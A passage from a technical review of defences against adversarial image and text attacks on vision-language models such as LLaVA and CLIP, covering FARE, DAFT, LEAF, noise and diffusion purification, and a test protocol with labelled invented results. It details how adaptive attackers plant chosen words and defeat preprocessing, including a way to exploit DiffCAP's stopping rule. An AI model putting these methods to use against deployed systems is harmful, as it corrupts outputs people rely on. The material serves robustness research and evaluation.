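FARE-4's score fell from 48.6 to 17.9 under a stronger attack with the same cap, so it was much less robust than the weaker attack had suggested. Targeted attacks with whole captions also largely succeeded against FARE-4 at 8/255, twice the cap it was trained for. Accuracy in image classification shows a similar decline beyond the training cap. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that FARE-2's accuracy fell from 70.6% on clean pictures to 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255.

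Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's robustness is limited because its features have to stay close to CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder in the last row, doesn't have this restriction. Its developers trained it on attacked pictures from the start, using image-text pairs from the web. With this encoder, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean pictures dropped by only one point on MSCOCO, but by 7.5 points on Flickr30K. LLaVA also has to be retrained to use the new features.

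Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA's language model on attacked images too. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the average captioning score under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the clean score from 96.1 to 92.1. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training cut the clean score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection against the ensemble attack, so training the language model is not a substitute for a robust encoder.

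Other methods also replace only the encoder, but they use text during training. Two examples are *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The second method, DAFT, adds a term to FARE's loss. This term requires each attacked picture to match its correct caption better than the most similar caption of another picture in the batch, by a margin of 0.2.

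DAFT's improvement over FARE is small. Under attack at 2/255, its average captioning score was 41.5, compared with 39.2 for FARE. On clean pictures, DAFT scored 80.8, FARE scored 82.7 and the undefended model scored 102.4. The captioning attacks were untargeted, so these results don't measure resistance to attacks that try to insert a chosen word. The competing captions used to train DAFT come from other pictures and usually differ from the correct caption in many words. Captions with a single wrong noun might be better training material against one-word attacks.

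### Protecting the text encoder against misspellings

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) presents LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. It trains the encoder to give a slightly misspelled sentence nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the correct sentence. The attacker may insert, delete or replace at most k characters.

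Characters have no gradient to follow in small steps, so the training searches for a harmful edit by trial:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence and try a space at each. Keep the position where the space moves the embedding furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most harmful one.
3. Update the encoder to bring the embedding of the edited sentence back towards the original.

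For the main models, the search rejects edits that create a new English word. It may turn "dog" into "dqg" but not into "fog". Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures at 74.7% before the text training, 72.6% after training with this rule, and 65.5% after training without it. Accuracy probably fell further without the rule because the training taught the encoder to ignore real differences, such as the one between "cat" and "car".

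The retrieval test used 1,000 MSCOCO queries. The attacker edited each query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated text. The table gives R@1, averaged over three such texts. The robust models combine a LEAF text encoder with a FARE image encoder.

| Model | Clean | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L, robust | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
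| OpenCLIP ViT-H, original | 58.6% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H, robust | 56.8% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g, original | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g, robust | 56.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

Editing two characters lowered recall by 18 points for the original ViT-L model and by 8 for the robust one. On clean queries, the robust models had lower recall than the originals, with losses ranging from 0.4 points for ViT-L to 4.7 for ViT-g. Because the robust models have two new encoders, these results don't show how much of that loss comes from LEAF and how much from FARE.

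There is no evidence that this protection extends to whole-word substitution. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left such attacks out because they often change a sentence's meaning, as 56.5% did in a study they cite. Replacing "dog" with "man" takes three character edits and puts a new English word in the sentence, so LEAF's training never includes it.

Full protection against word substitution would also be undesirable, because the encoder would then ignore words that change the meaning, which is the mistake FOIL tests for. LEAF does not test joint attacks on picture and text, and it offers no obvious protection against planted hubs, which need no change to the query.

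### Processing the picture before the model receives it

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and process the input to try to remove the perturbation. An adaptive attacker knows about this processing and includes it in the optimisation. If the processing is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random choices, as CAPatch did for printed patches.

The table shows how this applies to five common measures.

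| Measure | How it can weaken a perturbation | How an adaptive attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | averages out differences between neighbouring pixels | computes the gradient through the resizing |
| JPEG compression | discards fine detail | replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation |
| Added noise | disrupts precise pixel patterns | averages the loss over many noisy copies |
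| Purification | redraws the picture with a generative model | computes or approximates the gradient through the redrawing |
| Comparing altered copies | exposes words that change from copy to copy | optimises for the same word on all copies |

A test that applies compression only after computing the perturbation therefore gives an upper estimate of the protection.

#### Added noise

Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before giving them to a LLaVA model that used the ordinary CLIP encoder. Captioning scores rose from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. They explain that an attacked picture's features are in an unstable region, so noise moves them much more than it moves a clean picture's features.

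The benefit remained when the attacker averaged the loss over noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know what processing the user applies. Their noise tests measured general damage to captions and answers, not whether an attack produced a chosen word.

An attacker's chosen word might survive the noise if its lead over other words is large enough. In an invented example, an attack puts "cat" ahead of "dog" by 1 logit, and the noise shifts this gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. "Cat" stays ahead in 69% of runs. If the attacker optimises on noisy copies until the average lead is 4 logits, "cat" stays ahead in 98% of runs. The same noise can also change words in clean captions. If "dog" leads "puppy" by 0.4 logits in a clean picture, "puppy"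 replaces it in 42% of runs.

#### Purification

Purification usually relies on a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The defender adds noise to the picture to drown out the perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, describe a version, DiffCAP, that chooses the amount of noise for each picture:

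noisy picture = √α × attacked picture + √(1 − α) × random noise

DiffCAP lowers α from 1 in steps, adding noise to the picture each time. After each step, it compares the picture's embedding with the previous one. Once their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, DiffCAP stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the picture. At α = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 for pixels between −1 and 1. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale is about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

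Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores the original class under certain conditions. The proof treats the model as an image classifier and requires the correct class to be the most probable after noise is added to the clean picture. It doesn't guarantee any particular word in a caption. For example, strong noise could hide a small knife, and the diffusion model might then replace it with a phone. A tester should therefore also count the nouns that change in captions of clean pictures.

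An attacker could also target DiffCAP's stopping rule by looking for a perturbation that makes the embeddings settle early, so that DiffCAP stops before the noise has drowned out the perturbation. Fu and colleagues note that adaptive attackers defeated many earlier purifiers, and *CoDefend* (2025) describes simple preprocessing as often less effective against such attackers. Fu and colleagues evaluated DiffCAP on captioning, question answering and classification, but attacks that aim to change a single word need a separate test.

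#### Comparing altered copies

The defender can caption several copies of a picture, each with different cropping, compression or noise, and raise an alarm if the main noun changes. Suppose the attacked word has a 0.7 probability of surviving in each of five copies, independently. It then appears in all five captions 17% of the time, so the defender catches 83% of attacks. If the attacker optimises over such copies and raises the probability to 0.97, the word appears in all five captions 86% of the time and the defender catches 14% of attacks.

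False alarms limit how strict the comparison can be. If a correct noun has a 0.95 probability of staying in the caption of each copy, the captions disagree for 23% of clean pictures. Treating "dog" and "puppy" as the same word would reduce false alarms, but would also let an attacker swap one for the other undetected.

### A test procedure for one word

None of the evaluations of FARE, DAFT, LEAF or added noise described above measures how often an attacker can plant a chosen word and keep the rest of the caption. A tester can measure it as follows:

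1. **Fix the system.** Record the model's exact version, the prompt, the picture processing and the decoding rule. Use greedy decoding if the real system does. If it samples, caption every picture several times.
2. **Choose the pictures and words in advance.** Each target word and its synonyms must be absent from the clean captions of both the defended and the undefended model. Include likely substitutes, such as "cat" for "dog", and unlikely ones.
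3. **Fix the pixel budget.** State the cap, the pixel scale and the resolution. Save each attacked picture as an ordinary image file and reload it before scoring.
4. **Run a white-box attack through the whole system, including the defence.** Use thousands of steps and several random starts, with one loss term for the new word and another for the rest of the caption.
5. **Check that the attack works.** Remove the cap and run it again. The attacker can now turn the picture into a photo of the target object, so failure at this point means that the optimiser is at fault.
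6. **Run a transferred attack.** Compute perturbations on a model with the same original encoder, and separately on one with a different encoder.
7. **Run a control.** Add random noise with the same cap, and allow it as many tries per picture as the attack had.
8. **Score the word and the rest separately.** Count how many captions contain the target word, then how many of those keep all the other words.
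9. **Report clean performance.** Give a caption-quality score and the number of wrong nouns on unaltered pictures, with and without the defence.

For a removal attack, the tester starts with words that appear in the clean captions. For a text attack on retrieval, people should first confirm that each substitute word keeps the query's meaning.

### An example with 100 pictures

The results below are invented. Each picture has one target word, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

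| Test | Target word appears | Target word appears, other words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, white-box | 91% (83.8–95.2%) | 40% (30.9–49.8%) |
| Defended model, random noise | 1% (0.2–5.4%) | 0% (0–3.7%) |
| Defended model, transferred attack | 6% (2.8–12.5%) | 2% (0.6–7.0%) |
| Defended model, white-box without the defence in the gradient | 12% (7.0–19.8%) | 5% (2.2–11.2%) |
| Defended model, white-box through the defence | 38% (29.1–47.8%) | 14% (8.5–22.1%) |

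The intervals use Wilson's formula, which also works for rates near zero. For a measured rate p from n pictures, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.38 and n = 100, this gives 0.384 ± 0.093. Testing five target words on each of 100 pictures would give less precision than testing one word on each of 500 pictures, because results for the same picture tend to be correlated.

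The defence lowers the attack success rate from 91% to 38%. A tester who left the defence out when computing the gradient would report only 12%. Only 14 of the 38 successful attacks on the defended model left the rest of the caption unchanged.

The transferred attack's 6% is harder to interpret because its interval overlaps with that of random noise. Since both tests use the same pictures, the tester can look at those where the results differ. If the one picture that noise changed is also among the six that the attack changed, the results differ on five pictures, all changed only by the attack. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 6% of the time, so the tester needs more pictures.

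Whether the defence is worth using can depend on its results on unaltered pictures. Suppose the defended model names the wrong main object in 9 of the 100 unaltered pictures and the undefended model in 4. If attackers alter one picture in every 1,000, the defence prevents about half an error per 1,000 pictures and adds about 50. It would be worth using only if attackers altered more than about 9% of the pictures, or if a planted word did far more harm than an ordinary mistake.
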